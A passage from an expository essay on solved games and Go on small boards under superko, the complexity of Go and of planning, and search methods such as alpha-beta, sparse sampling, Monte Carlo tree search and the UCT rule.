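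A version of this argument, called strategy stealing, works for the full Go board. Van der Werf and Winands (2009), in *Solving Go for Rectangular Boards*, point out that White cannot force a win when there is no komi. If White had a winning strategy, Black could pass on the first move and then use that strategy with the colours reversed. If White also passed, the game would end in a tie. So Black can get at least a tie on the 19 by 19 board, although nobody knows how. The argument does not show who wins with a komi of 7.5.

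### Checkers and Othello

Researchers call a game ultra-weakly solved if they know only the result of perfect play, as with Hex on large boards. Checkers and Othello are weakly solved, meaning that researchers also have a strategy that achieves this result from the starting position. Connect Four is strongly solved, because Böck's table covers every position.

Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) proved in *Checkers Is Solved* that checkers, which has about 5 × 10^20 positions, is a draw with perfect play. Their project began in 1989 and worked both forward from the start of the game and backward from the end. Working backward, their programs solved every position with one piece, then every position with two, and so on up to ten. The resulting database covers 3.9 × 10^13 positions in 237 gigabytes. Because players must capture when they can, most games soon reach a position in the database.

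A program also searched forward from the opening using proof-number search, which estimates how much work it would take to prove the result of each unsettled position and repeatedly picks the one that looks easiest. Alpha-beta pruning and merging reduced about 300 three-move openings to 19 that the team had to solve. The forward search examined about 10^14 positions, roughly one in every five million in the game.

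Othello has about 10^28 positions and 10^58 lines of play. Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, proved that it is also a draw. Takizawa began with about three million positions with 50 empty squares, not counting mirror images or positions with no legal move. An existing Othello program estimated the result of each. Takizawa then chose 2,587 positions whose estimates, if all correct, would together prove a draw, and set out to prove those estimates.

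That required solving 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares, and the program examined about 1.5 × 10^18 positions in total. At the speed Takizawa reports, this would take a single 3-gigahertz processor core about 1,300 years. The program used the estimates only to choose where to search, so a bad estimate could waste time but not make the proof wrong. Much of the work went into positions where one side already seemed clearly ahead, because a proof must establish the result even where a player would take it for granted.

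Takizawa's program, a weak solution, never loses from the starting position, but it may only draw when an opponent's mistake would have let it win. *Semi-Strongly Solved* (Takizawa, 2024) proposes a level of solution that fixes this. It covers every position that can arise if at least one player always plays perfectly, and leaves out those that require mistakes by both. For Connect Four, a strong solution covers 9,074 times as many positions.

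### Solving small Go boards

By 2009, van der Werf and Winands had solved most rectangular Go boards of up to 30 points, using alpha-beta search and a transposition table. Their results corrected several published analyses by human players. On the 3 by 7 board, Black can capture everything and win by 21 points, not by 5 as people had thought. The program found the 5-point win when it searched 23 moves ahead. Its result didn't change until it searched 39 moves ahead and found the 21-point win, so a player who stopped at 30 moves would have had no sign of the larger win.

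These solutions used the basic ko rule, which is simpler than superko and forbids only an immediate recapture that restores the previous position. The program had special rules for longer repetitions. Kharma and Schintke (2026), in *Solving Go under Positional Superko*, solved many of the same boards under the full superko rule.

Superko makes solving much harder because the value of a position depends on how the players got there. The same stones can be a win after one history and a loss after another, if an earlier position makes the winning capture illegal. So a program cannot safely reuse a result when it reaches the same stones by a different route. It could store a separate result for every history, but then it would rarely find a match. An earlier version of van der Werf's program took 3.3 seconds to solve the 4 by 4 board with basic ko and 1.1 hours with a version of superko.

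Superko also makes the knowledge that lets programs stop early less reliable. A chain that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is normally safe, because the opponent cannot fill both. A program can then award the surrounding territory without playing on. But to keep that territory, the owner may have to capture stones the opponent places inside it, and superko may forbid the capture.

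Moves that look pointless can matter. Filling one's own eye never helps under basic ko, so programs can ignore it. But Kharma and Schintke found that on a 1-by-12 board, Black sometimes needs to fill an eye to win. At move 31 of one proof, Black does this and lets White capture three stones, because the sacrifice changes which positions can legally occur later.

### Reusing proofs under superko

Kharma and Schintke's main advance is a theorem about when a proof remains valid after a different history. Suppose their program, Sanko, has proved that Black wins from a position, and later reaches the same arrangement of stones through a different sequence of moves. The new history matters only because it may change which moves are legal. The proof still works if the history forbids one of White's moves, since White has fewer options, but it may fail if the history forbids a move that Black needs.

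Sanko therefore checks whether any board that Black creates in the proof has already occurred in the new history. It also does not transfer proofs in which the old history made one of White's moves illegal, because White could gain that move under the new history. Finally, it checks that White has not previously captured a black stone inside territory that the proof counts as safely Black's.

To save memory, Sanko stores a short summary of the boards in each proof instead of a full list. As a result, it sometimes rejects a proof that would have worked, but it never accepts one that fails. Checking a proof takes time proportional to the length of the game so far, regardless of the proof's size.

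Kharma and Schintke tested the effect of proof transfer on the 3 by 7 board. They measured effort in expansions, which are calls of the search procedure on a position, including repeat visits. Sanko needed 664 billion expansions without proof transfer and 112 million with it, about 6,000 times fewer, and reached the same result.

Sanko solved the 5 by 5 board, where Black wins all 25 points, in about a minute and a half using 192 threads. With six threads it took 16 minutes, compared with 5.25 hours for the previous best program running six processes on a laptop. Part of that difference comes from better hardware. Sanko also solved the 5 by 6 board, which Black wins by 4 points. That took nearly 19 hours, most of it spent proving that Black cannot win by more.

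The choice of rules changes the result on the 4 by 7 board, where Black wins all 28 points under the earlier rules but only 12 under superko. Kharma and Schintke replayed the line that van der Werf and Winands had published as perfect play, and found that under superko White could escape after Black's 25th move. If Black then attacks in the obvious way, White captures a stone, and superko forbids Black from recapturing. Every other move on the board would leave Black's own group one move from capture, so Black has to pass. White passes too, and the game ends with White's stones still on the board. Under the earlier rules, Black's pass would lift the ban and the game would continue, so Black could recapture and take everything.

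Another way to reuse a proof is to show that most of the board doesn't affect it. In *Relevance-Zone Reduction in Game Solving*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied 7 by 7 Killall-Go, a variant in which White wins by keeping a single group alive. Their program records the points a proof depends on, called its relevance zone, and reuses the proof for any position that matches on those points. By solving the same positions repeatedly with parts of the board off limits, they reduced the average zone from 26.5 points to 22.8. The other 26 or so of the 49 points can vary, so one proof can cover up to 3^26, or about 2.5 trillion, arrangements of the board.

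### From 30 points to 361

The table compares the number of positions in each game with the work a proof took. The position counts for the 4 by 7 and 5 by 6 boards come from Tromp and Farnebäck's approximation formula. The measures of effort differ slightly, because the Go figures count repeat visits to positions and Böck's method handled positions in groups.

| Game | Legal positions | Effort | Result with perfect play |
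|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 4.5 × 10^12 | all positions, in groups | first player wins |
| Checkers | 5 × 10^20 | about 10^14 positions, plus the database | draw |
| Othello | about 10^28 | 1.5 × 10^18 positions | draw |
| Go, 5 by 5 | 4.1 × 10^11 | 2 × 10^9 expansions | Black by 25 |
| Go, 4 by 7 | about 10^13 | 8 × 10^10 expansions | Black by 12 |
| Go, 5 by 6 | about 9 × 10^13 | 1.6 × 10^12 expansions | Black by 4 |
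| Go, 6 by 6 | 6.3 × 10^16 | 10^14 expansions or more (estimate) | unknown |

Solving Go has taken more search, relative to the number of positions, than solving the other games. The 5 by 6 proof took about one expansion for every 60 positions, while Othello took one examined position for every 6.6 billion. Kharma and Schintke found that on boards with at least two rows, effort grows about tenfold for every two to three points added. They estimate that the 6 by 6 board would take about 50 days on one of their machines, and perhaps longer. If effort grows tenfold for every two points, it would take about ten times that long. Van der Werf and Winands expected programs like theirs to solve this board by 2014, but it was still unsolved as of October 2026.

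The following figures extend these trends to the full board of 361 points. They are only illustrative arithmetic, because the trends come from Go on at most 30 points or from other games.

| Assumption | Effort for 19 by 19 Go |
|---|---|
| Tenfold growth for every 2 points, starting from 5 by 6 | about 10^178 |
| Tenfold growth for every 3 points, starting from 5 by 6 | about 10^122 |
| Same ratio of exponents as 5 by 6 Go (12.2 to 14.0) | about 10^149 |
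| Same ratio of exponents as checkers (14 to 20.7) | about 10^115 |
| Same ratio of exponents as Othello (18.2 to 28) | about 10^111 |

Some of the results are above 10^120 and others are below it, and small changes in the assumptions change them greatly. Each expansion or examined position also takes many elementary operations. Allowing a million operations for each would push the checkers figure just over the limit but leave the Othello figure below it. The trends within Go all imply an impossible amount of work, and they are probably the better guide to what current methods could do.

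However, none of these trends limits what a better method could do. Proof transfer alone saved a factor of 6,000 on a board of 21 points. Almost every Go strategy is too long to write down in the visible universe, but a perfect one might be among the few with a short description, as it is in Nim. Counts of positions, games or strategies cannot exclude this, and neither can theorems about how difficulty grows with board size. The counts only rule out solving Go by going through all its games. Until someone solves it another way, a program playing on the full board must usually leave options unexamined without proof that they are worse.

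## What complexity theory proves about planning

Complexity theory can sometimes rule out clever methods as well as exhaustive ones, because its theorems cover every program for a problem. However, they describe how the work grows as the problem gets larger, so they apply to Go on boards of every size, not to the 19 by 19 board in particular.

### Complexity classes

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of its input length n, such as n^2 or n^3. Complexity theorists call a problem tractable if it has a polynomial-time algorithm. In exponential time, the number of steps can grow like 2^n. Complexity classes group problems by the time or memory needed to solve them.

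| Class | Problems it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | a program can solve them in polynomial time | finding a winning move in Nim |
| NP | a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time | rearranging stacks of blocks in at most a given number of moves |
| PSPACE | a program can solve them with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes | deciding who wins from a Hex position |
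| EXPTIME | a program can solve them in exponential time | deciding who wins from a Go position under Japanese rules |
| EXPSPACE | a program can solve them with an exponential amount of memory | deciding who wins from a Go position under superko |

Each class contains the ones above it. PSPACE lies inside EXPTIME, for example, because a memory of s bits has only 2^s possible states. A program that returns to an earlier state loops forever, so one that finishes must do so within about 2^s steps.

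Nobody has proved that P differs from NP, or even from PSPACE. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each proved Valiant's conjecture that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that researchers had regarded the conjecture as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s.

P and EXPTIME do differ, as Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns showed in 1965. Take a program D that reads the text of another program, runs that program on its own text for up to 2^n steps, where n is the length of the text, and then gives the opposite answer. D needs exponential time. No polynomial-time program can match D's answers in every case, because D would run that program on its own text, see it finish within the limit, and contradict it. (If the text is too short for this, blank lines can make it longer.)

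A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time, and complete if it also belongs to the class. EXPTIME-hard problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. PSPACE-hard problems also have none if P differs from PSPACE, which nearly all researchers believe but no one has proved.

### Go on boards of every size

The 19 by 19 Go board has a finite number of positions, so in principle a program could store an answer for each and look it up in a fixed time. Complexity theorists class such a problem as easy, even though the table would not fit in the visible universe. They therefore study Go on an n by n board and ask how the required computation grows with n.

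Lichtenstein and Sipser proved in *GO is Polynomial-Space Hard* (1980) that deciding who wins from an arbitrary Go position is PSPACE-hard. They started from a problem known to be PSPACE-complete, in which two players take turns setting the variables of a logical formula and one of them tries to make it true. They translated this into generalised geography, a game in which players push a marker along one-way arrows between points, never returning to a point, and whoever cannot move loses. They then redrew the arrows so that none crossed, because a Go board is flat, and built Go positions in which the players are in effect playing that game. Anyone who could quickly decide the winner from any Go position could therefore solve every problem in PSPACE quickly.

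Any game that must end within a polynomial number of moves belongs to PSPACE, because a program can search it one line of play at a time and store only the current line. Go can last far longer, since captures clear space for new stones. In 1983 J. M. Robson used this to prove that Go is EXPTIME-complete under Japanese rules, which have the basic ko rule but no superko. His construction relies on many kos, places where the players could keep recapturing a single stone. The result rules out a polynomial-time algorithm outright.

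Parts of Go are hard too. *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History* (2026) cites earlier proofs that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether a group of stones can survive, and even whether a chain can escape a ladder, a chase in which the attacker repeatedly leaves the chain with one liberty. The survey *Go Complexities* extends the hardness results to a version of Go in which the players see only part of the board.

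These theorems describe how hard the worst positions become as the board grows, and the empty board may be much easier. In Hex, for example, deciding who wins from an arbitrary position is PSPACE-complete, but a short strategy-stealing argument shows that the first player wins from an empty board of any size. A growth rate also doesn't determine how many steps an algorithm needs at a particular board size. For a board of 361 points, an exponential algorithm that takes 1.01^361 steps would need only about 36, while a polynomial one that takes 361^100 steps would need about 10^256.

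### The status of Go under superko

Robson's proof does not apply under superko, the rule that forbids repeating an earlier board position. The survey *Playing Games with Algorithms* explains that the proof depends on Japanese rules both to show that exponential time is enough and to show that much less time is not. For other rules, the survey reports only that Go is PSPACE-hard and belongs to EXPSPACE. The upper bound is higher because a program may have to remember which positions have already occurred, and that list can be exponentially long.

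Robson also studied other games that ban repetition, and those results suggest that superko could make Go EXPSPACE-hard. But kos alone cannot produce the extra difficulty. If nothing on the board changes except kos, each capture can later be reversed, so the game amounts to moving a marker along two-way links between positions without ever revisiting one. If all the positions can be divided into linked pairs, the first player wins by always moving to the current position's partner, which is guaranteed to be unvisited. A similar test works when some positions have no partner. The test takes polynomial time in the number of positions, which is exponential time in the size of the board, so this version of Go stays in EXPTIME.

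*Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History* shows that Go with a no-repetition rule is EXPSPACE-complete if the input includes a succinct history, a short description that can stand for a very long list of earlier positions. This rules out a polynomial-time algorithm for that version of the problem. It does not by itself rule one out for positions given without such a history, where the argument still depends on the belief that P differs from PSPACE.

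### Planning when every state is on a list

Outside board games, the standard model of planning under uncertainty is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states and a set of actions. For each state and action, it specifies a reward and the probability of each possible next state. The planner looks for a strategy that maximises the expected total reward.

If a table lists every state, backward induction solves the problem in polynomial time. With N states, k actions and a horizon of H steps, it takes about H × k × N^2 operations. For 1,000 states, 10 actions and 50 steps, that is 500 million operations, which take a laptop about a second. When the process has no fixed end, planners usually discount later rewards and can find the best strategy by linear programming, which means optimising a weighted sum subject to linear constraints. The program has one variable for each state's value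 and one constraint for each state-action pair.

In 1987 Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved that these problems are complete for P, so they are among the hardest tractable problems. Dividing the work among many processors probably cannot make them dramatically faster to solve.

Planning over a list of states is difficult because the list can be very long. A warehouse robot might describe its surroundings with 100 yes-or-no facts, such as whether a door is open, which allow 2^100 states, or about 1.3 × 10^30. Each extra fact doubles the number of states, so an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of states takes time exponential in the number of facts.

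### STRIPS planning

A planner can work directly from the facts that describe a problem, without listing every possible state. Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson introduced the best-known language for doing this, STRIPS, in 1971. Each STRIPS action has preconditions, which must hold before the planner can use it, and effects, which make some facts true and others false.

Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether any plan reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete, even if no action has more than two preconditions and two effects. The problem is hard partly because plans can be extremely long. Suppose three facts represent the digits of a binary number, all starting at 0. Each of three actions turns one digit from 0 to 1 and resets the lower digits to 0, but works only if all the lower digits are 1. The only way to reach 111 is to go through 001, 010, 011 and so on, which takes seven actions.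 With 100 facts and 100 actions of this kind, the shortest plan has about 1.3 × 10^30 actions. Michael Littman showed in 1997 that the problem becomes EXPTIME-complete if actions have random effects.

Some restricted kinds of planning are tractable if any working plan will do, even though finding the shortest plan is NP-hard. In one kind, actions need only that certain facts be true, and they never make a fact false. The planner can use every available action until nothing new becomes true. With 100 facts, at most 100 of those actions can add a new one. Similarly, a robot rearranging stacks of blocks can always put every block on the table and then build the required stacks, which takes at most two moves per block, but Naresh Gupta and Dana Nau proved that finding the fewest moves is NP-hard.

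### Partly observed problems

Planning is harder when the planner cannot see the state. It may need to base each decision on everything it has observed so far, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that this problem is PSPACE-complete even if the number of steps is no greater than the number of states. If the planner observes nothing, the problem is NP-complete, because a strategy is then a fixed sequence of actions.

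When the number of steps is unlimited, no algorithm can solve some planning problems, however long it runs. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that no program can always determine whether some plan reaches a goal with more than a given probability. Discounting later rewards makes approximation possible, because the planner can stop looking ahead once the remaining rewards are too small to matter.

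### Sparse sampling

Michael Kearns, Yishay Mansour and Andrew Ng showed in 1999 that a planner can choose a nearly optimal action in a Markov decision process without listing the states. Their method needs a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a reward and a random next state. The planner simulates each action C times from the current state, then repeats this from every next state it reaches, up to H steps ahead. It estimates the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the average value of the sampled next states. The estimated value of a state is the value of its best action.

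Suppose a planner has two steps left, chooses between actions L and R at each step, and does not discount later rewards. It samples each action three times, which takes it to six states. At each of those states, it again samples both actions three times and keeps the higher average reward.

| First action | Immediate reward | Estimated values of the three next states | Average | Total estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
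| L | 1 | 2, 3, 1 | 2 | 3 |
| R | 0 | 5, 4, 3 | 4 | 4 |

The planner chooses R after calling the simulator 6 times for the first step and 6 × 6 = 36 times for the second, or 42 times in all. The number of calls would be the same for 100 states or 2^100, because the planner does no work on states it never samples. Three samples are too few to be reliable. If all three next states sampled after R had happened to be worth 2, the planner would have chosen L.

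The number of simulator calls depends heavily on the horizon. With two actions and three samples, looking 10 steps ahead takes about 73 million calls, and looking 20 steps ahead takes about 4 × 10^15. Guaranteeing a good choice takes far more. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, each step halves the weight of later rewards, and the planner wants to come within 0.1 of the best possible total. The formulas of Kearns, Mansour and Ng then give a horizon of 9 steps and tens of millions of samples per action at each state, or about 10^70 calls. They also proved that any planner that learns about the problem only through such a simulator needs, in the worst case, a number of calls that grows exponentially with the horizon.

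Sampling reduces the number of chance outcomes a planner must consider, but not the number of actions. In Go, each move leads to exactly one position, so one sample per move is enough. Sparse sampling therefore doesn't shrink the search, and the planner still has about 250 moves to try at every step.

### Storing a reaction to every situation

Another way to avoid planning at the time of choice is to do all of it beforehand. In the late 1980s several researchers proposed robots that would look up an action for whatever situation their sensors detected. Marcel Schoppers called a complete set of such reactions a universal plan. It resembles a strategy in the strict sense, but depends only on the current situation.

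In 1989, Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning*, argued that these plans would be too large to store. If a robot has n independent yes-or-no sensors, it can face 2^n situations. With a possible actions, which it can combine freely, there are (2^a)^(2^n) different universal plans. Suppose the robot stores its plan as an electronic circuit of g gates, each with two inputs. There are 16 types of gate, and each input and each action can connect to any of the g + n signals from gates and sensors. That gives at most

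16^g × (g + n)^(2g + a)

circuits, and each one represents at most one plan.

With 10 sensors and one action, there are 2^1,024 plans, but circuits of up to 62 gates can represent fewer than 2^1,020 of them, so nearly all the plans need at least 63 gates. The same calculation gives a minimum of about 20 million gates for 30 sensors and about 7 × 10^27 for 100. Ginsberg describes the growth as on the order of 2^n for n sensors. These figures are smaller than 2^n by a factor of roughly 2n, which makes little difference for large n.

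The calculation is sound, but it applies to typical plans, which assign actions to situations at random. A useful plan has regularities that may allow a short description, as a perfect Go strategy might. Ginsberg acknowledged that a computer running a planning program is also a collection of gates, so his count might seem to show that planning is impossible too. He answered that people do solve planning problems by "figuring out what to do", that programs could do the same, and that this depends on a predictable environment. He called his argument delicate. He asked Schoppers for a reason to think that the problems robots face have compact universal plans.

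One of his test cases was stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". The blocks have more than 9! = 362,880 arrangements, and Nilsson had built a universal plan only by adding sensors designed for the task, including one that reported how much of the word was already in place. David Chapman replied in *Penguins Can Make Cake* (1989) with a program called Blockhead, which solved the problem with a fixed circuit and a simulated visual system. Because the visual system could mark a block and keep track of it, the circuit could react to "the block I have marked" and did not need a separate reaction for every arrangement. Chapman's example shows that a plan can be much smaller than the number of situations it covers, but not how many other tasks have a structure that allows this.

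Schoppers replied in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (1989). A cache stores answers worked out earlier, because looking them up is faster than recomputing them. Ginsberg accepted storing reactions to likely situations and using approximate plans for tasks such as walking, but he objected to storing everything, because a robot limited to a fixed approximate plan cannot improve its choices by thinking longer. Nilsson proposed making "plan" one of the stored reactions, for situations where the robot has no good action ready.

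Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis had already found firmer evidence against planning everything in advance, and their evidence does not depend on random plans. They showed that in partly observed problems, a planner most likely cannot act optimally with polynomial time and memory during the task, even after unlimited computation beforehand.

### Hardness beliefs that changed in 2026

Many results in complexity theory depend on unproved hypotheses, and several of these turned out to be false in late 2026. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) refuted two in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. The 3SUM hypothesis held that finding three numbers in a list of n that add up to zero takes about n^2 steps, and the APSP hypothesis held that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n places takes about n^3. Anthropic's model Claude discovered a new way to compute selected entries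 of a matrix product, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and extended. Earlier researchers had translated both problems into this kind of calculation to argue that the calculation was hard. Those translations now give algorithms that take about n^1.9992 steps for 3SUM and n^2.9995 for APSP. Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026), in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*, soon found a different algorithm for 3SUM.

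Finding shortest routes is a planning problem in which every state is listed and nothing is random, so the second result applies directly to planning. Ignoring constant factors, the saving is only about 0.7% for a map with a million places, and the time would halve only for a map with about 10^602 places. A planner with a single start and a single goal needs only one route, which older algorithms can find in time nearly proportional to the number of links.

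On October 26, OpenAI and Anthropic announced refutations of the exponential time hypothesis. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n yes-or-no variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve at most three of them. It held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows at least as fast as 2^(εn) for some constant ε above zero. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new algorithms take 2^(O(n log log n / √log n)) steps, which eventually grows more slowly. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes a simpler proof that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published a month later.

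The argument about Go is missing the premise that only evaluating every option could prove which one is best. Researchers had based hundreds of results on a similar belief about 3-SAT, which the refutation showed to be wrong. But Brunner and colleagues show that most of those results still hold in slightly weaker form under an older hypothesis, from 1990, which the new algorithms do not contradict. For example, the refuted hypothesis ruled out any algorithm substantially faster than 2^√n for finding the shortest round trip through n points on a plane. The 1990 hypothesis still rules out a running time of 2^(n^c) for any c below one half, such as 0.49.

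The algorithms have no practical use at present. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculated that even in the most favourable case, with as many conditions as variables, an improved version of Anthropic's method would become faster than the best earlier methods only at about 2^420 conditions, or 10^126. That is more than the visible universe could store, even by Lloyd's larger estimate. Russell Impagliazzo, who proposed the hypothesis with Ramamohan Paturi, told The Standard that he expected no immediate consequences for almost all people (*Shock, vindication, regret*, 2026).

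The November results on linear programming are closer to the methods that planners use. Earlier polynomial-time algorithms needed more arithmetic operations when the numbers in the problem had more digits. In a strongly polynomial algorithm, the number of operations depends only on how many numbers there are. In October, *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity* (2026) still described the existence of such an algorithm as an outstanding open question. Huiberts reports in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that OpenAI answered it a month later with an algorithm that works for every linear program. Decision processes with listed states therefore have a strongly polynomial algorithm too. Yinyu Ye had proved this in 2011 for a fixed discount rate, and the new result removes that condition.

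OpenAI also disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The simplex method, a standard way to solve linear programs, moves from corner to corner along the edges of a many-sided shape. The disproof shows that on some shapes, even the shortest path between two corners is too long for the method to follow in polynomial time. Discounted decision processes avoid this problem because each corner of their shape corresponds to a strategy and each edge changes the action in one state, so a path between two corners never needs more edges than there are states.

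None of these results changes the fact that STRIPS planning is PSPACE-complete or that Go under Japanese rules is EXPTIME-hard, and the Go result does not depend on any unproved hypothesis. They also do not reduce the number of states. To plan for the robot with 100 yes-or-no facts, the new linear programming algorithm would first have to read a problem with 1.3 × 10^30 variables.

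## How programs choose which moves to examine

A selective planner skips some options without proving that they are worse. It can save work by considering fewer moves at each position, which reduces the breadth of the search, or by stopping before the end of the game and estimating who is ahead, which reduces the depth. In Go, neither is enough alone. A program would have to examine about 10^105 lines if it considered only 5 moves at each position but played every line out for 150 moves, and about 10^24 if it considered all 250 moves but stopped after 10. With 5 moves at each of 10 turns, there are fewer than 10 million lines, which an ordinary computer can handle. The hard part is picking the right 5 moves and judging the positions where the search stops.

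### Shannon's type A and type B programs

Both designs that Shannon sketched in 1950 stop searching before the game ends, so they need an evaluation function, a rule that estimates how good a position is without playing it out. His example for chess counts 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. The king counts 200, so that checkmate outweighs everything else. The function takes off half a point for each badly placed pawn, adds a tenth for each legal move, and subtracts Black's total from White's.

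A type A program examines every line to a fixed depth, evaluates the final positions and works backward by minimax. Looking three moves ahead for each side requires about 10^9 evaluations. At one per microsecond, a rate Shannon called very optimistic, each move would take more than 16 minutes. He also expected such a program to play badly, because it would stop at the same depth even in the middle of an exchange of pieces.

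A type B program chooses how far to follow each line and which moves to examine. It follows a line until the position is stable, meaning roughly that no piece is under serious attack, searching at least two moves deep and at most about ten. It also scores each move by how much it deserves attention. Checks and captures score high, defensive moves lower, and most other moves lower still. The program requires a higher score as the search gets deeper, so it examines fewer and fewer side lines.

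Shannon based this screening of moves on how people play. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot had asked chess masters to think aloud while choosing a move, and one of them considered only 16 lines and 44 positions. But Shannon warned that the screening must not discard moves that merely look bad. Leaving a piece where the opponent can take it is often very strong, because the opponent may lose the game by taking it.

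### Why full-width search worked in chess

Programmers tried both designs in the 1950s. Lecture notes from UC Irvine's *ICS 180A, Spring 1997* describe a type A program at Los Alamos that took 12 minutes to look four moves ahead on a simplified 6 by 6 board. A type B program on an IBM 704 looked four moves ahead in full chess in 8 minutes and played like a passable amateur. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's page *Claude Shannon*, type B remained more popular until the 1970s, when faster computers and better search methods made type A programs stronger.

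The main improvement was alpha-beta pruning, which skips moves that cannot affect the result. With 30 choices per move and the best possible move order, looking six moves ahead takes about 54,000 evaluations instead of 729 million. The search misses nothing within that depth, whereas a type B program can lose because its screening rejected one important move. Counting pieces also works fairly well in chess, because many mistakes soon lead to the loss of a piece, which a search a few moves deep will find. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which combined a fast alpha-beta search with a hand-tuned evaluation function, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov.

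Strong chess programs also use shortcuts that are not guaranteed to be correct. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes several used by Stockfish, a leading open-source chess program. In null-move pruning, the program lets one side pass. If that side still stands well enough for a cutoff, the program assumes that a real move would be at least as good and stops searching the position. The assumption fails in zugzwang, where every legal move makes things worse, so Stockfish uses simple rules to guess when zugzwang is likely. Stockfish also searches promising lines more deeply than others. It is therefore a selective planner, though it is much closer to type A than to type B.

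### The horizon effect

A program that stops at a fixed depth can badly misjudge a position because it doesn't examine the moves that follow. If the last move it examines is White's queen taking Black's queen, the evaluation function puts White nine points ahead, although Black is about to recapture. Shannon described this problem, and in the 1970s the computer scientist Hans Berliner named it the horizon effect.

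The same limit can lead a program to give up pieces needlessly. Suppose White has a trapped bishop that Black will capture on the fourth move from now, and White's program looks six moves ahead. White can first offer two pawns, one after the other, that Black has to take. This delays the capture of the bishop by four moves, to the eighth. At the sixth move, White is two pawns down but still has the bishop, so the program scores this line at −2, compared with −3 for losing the bishop at once. It therefore gives up both pawns, and then loses the bishop too.

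Stockfish handles unfinished exchanges with quiescence search, which follows captures and checks until the position is quiet before evaluating it. This helps less with the trapped bishop, because the position after six moves may look quiet. Searching deeper catches this mistake, but the program can still miss what lies beyond the new limit, as one program at first missed a 21-point win on the 3 by 7 Go board. Ladders cause similar trouble on the full board. The chase can run diagonally for dozens of moves, and its result may depend on a single stone near the far corner.

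### Why it failed in Go

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, note that alpha-beta search with an evaluation function had become superhuman in chess, checkers and Othello but had not been effective in Go. One reason is that Go has more choices per move. With 250 choices per move, a program that always examines the best move first needs about 31 million evaluations to look six moves ahead. With the same number of evaluations, a chess program could look nearly ten moves ahead.

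The other reason is that nobody could write a good evaluation function for Go. All stones have the same value, and whether a group will survive may depend on fights that have barely started. Modern Descartes' essay *From GnuGo to AlphaGo Zero* (2025) points out that a player who has captured a large group of stones may feel ahead, while a stronger player sees several moves wasted on stones that neither side needed. GnuGo, a program that experts wrote rule by rule, had separate modules for invasions, openings, capturing races and other parts of the game. It often concentrated on one area when another mattered more, and used moves to secure groups that were already almost certainly safe. The essay puts it at about the 25th percentile of casual players.

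### Monte Carlo tree search

A Go position is hard to judge until the game is finished, when scoring it is easy. Monte Carlo evaluation therefore plays the position out to the end many times with quick, partly random moves. These games are called playouts. If Black wins 70 of 100 playouts, the position's estimated value for Black is 0.70.

On its own, this method reached only weak amateur level in Go. An opponent that plays at random often misses the one reply that refutes a bad move, so move C in Plaat's small tree, with scores of 1, 6 and 5, has the best average but isn't the best move.

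Monte Carlo tree search corrects this by gradually giving more attention to strong replies. *On the Convergence Rate of MCTS for the Optimal Value Estimation* (2024) credits the name to Rémi Coulom, who introduced the method in 2006. The program builds a tree of positions in memory, starting with only the current one, and repeats four steps:

1. **Selection.** It moves down the tree from the current position, choosing a move at each step by a rule that weighs results so far against how little the program has tried each move.
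2. **Expansion.** When it reaches the edge of the tree, it adds a new position.
3. **Playout.** It plays the game out quickly from there.
4. **Back-up.** It adds the result to the record of every move it selected on the way down.

Suppose Black's move A has won 6 of 10 playouts, and White's reply X has won 3 of 4 for White. The next simulation goes through A and X, adds a position to the search tree, and ends in a win for Black. A's win rate rises from 0.60 to 7 out of 11, or 0.64. X's falls from 0.75 to 3 out of 5, or 0.60, so White's other replies look better by comparison, and the program may try one of them next.

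This brings the averages closer to minimax values. In Plaat's tree, if 90 of 100 visits to C go to the reply worth 1 and the other two replies get 5 each, the average for C is 1.45, compared with 4 if all three replies were visited equally. When time runs out, the program usually plays the move with the most visits.

### The UCT rule

The best-known selection rule comes from Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, also from 2006. They treated each position as a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. A gambler who always plays the machine with the best record may miss a better one after a few unlucky tries, while one who keeps testing every machine wastes money. Their method, UCT, chooses the move with the highest value of

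mean + c √(ln N / n)

where the mean is the move's average result, N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number of visits to the move, and c is a constant that controls how much the program explores. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks each time the program tries the move and slowly grows while the program tries others.

Here is the calculation for a position with 100 visits, three moves and c = 1:

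| Move | Visits | Mean | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 | 0.55 | 0.277 | 0.827 |
| Second | 30 | 0.50 | 0.392 | 0.892 |
| Third | 10 | 0.45 | 0.679 | 1.129 |

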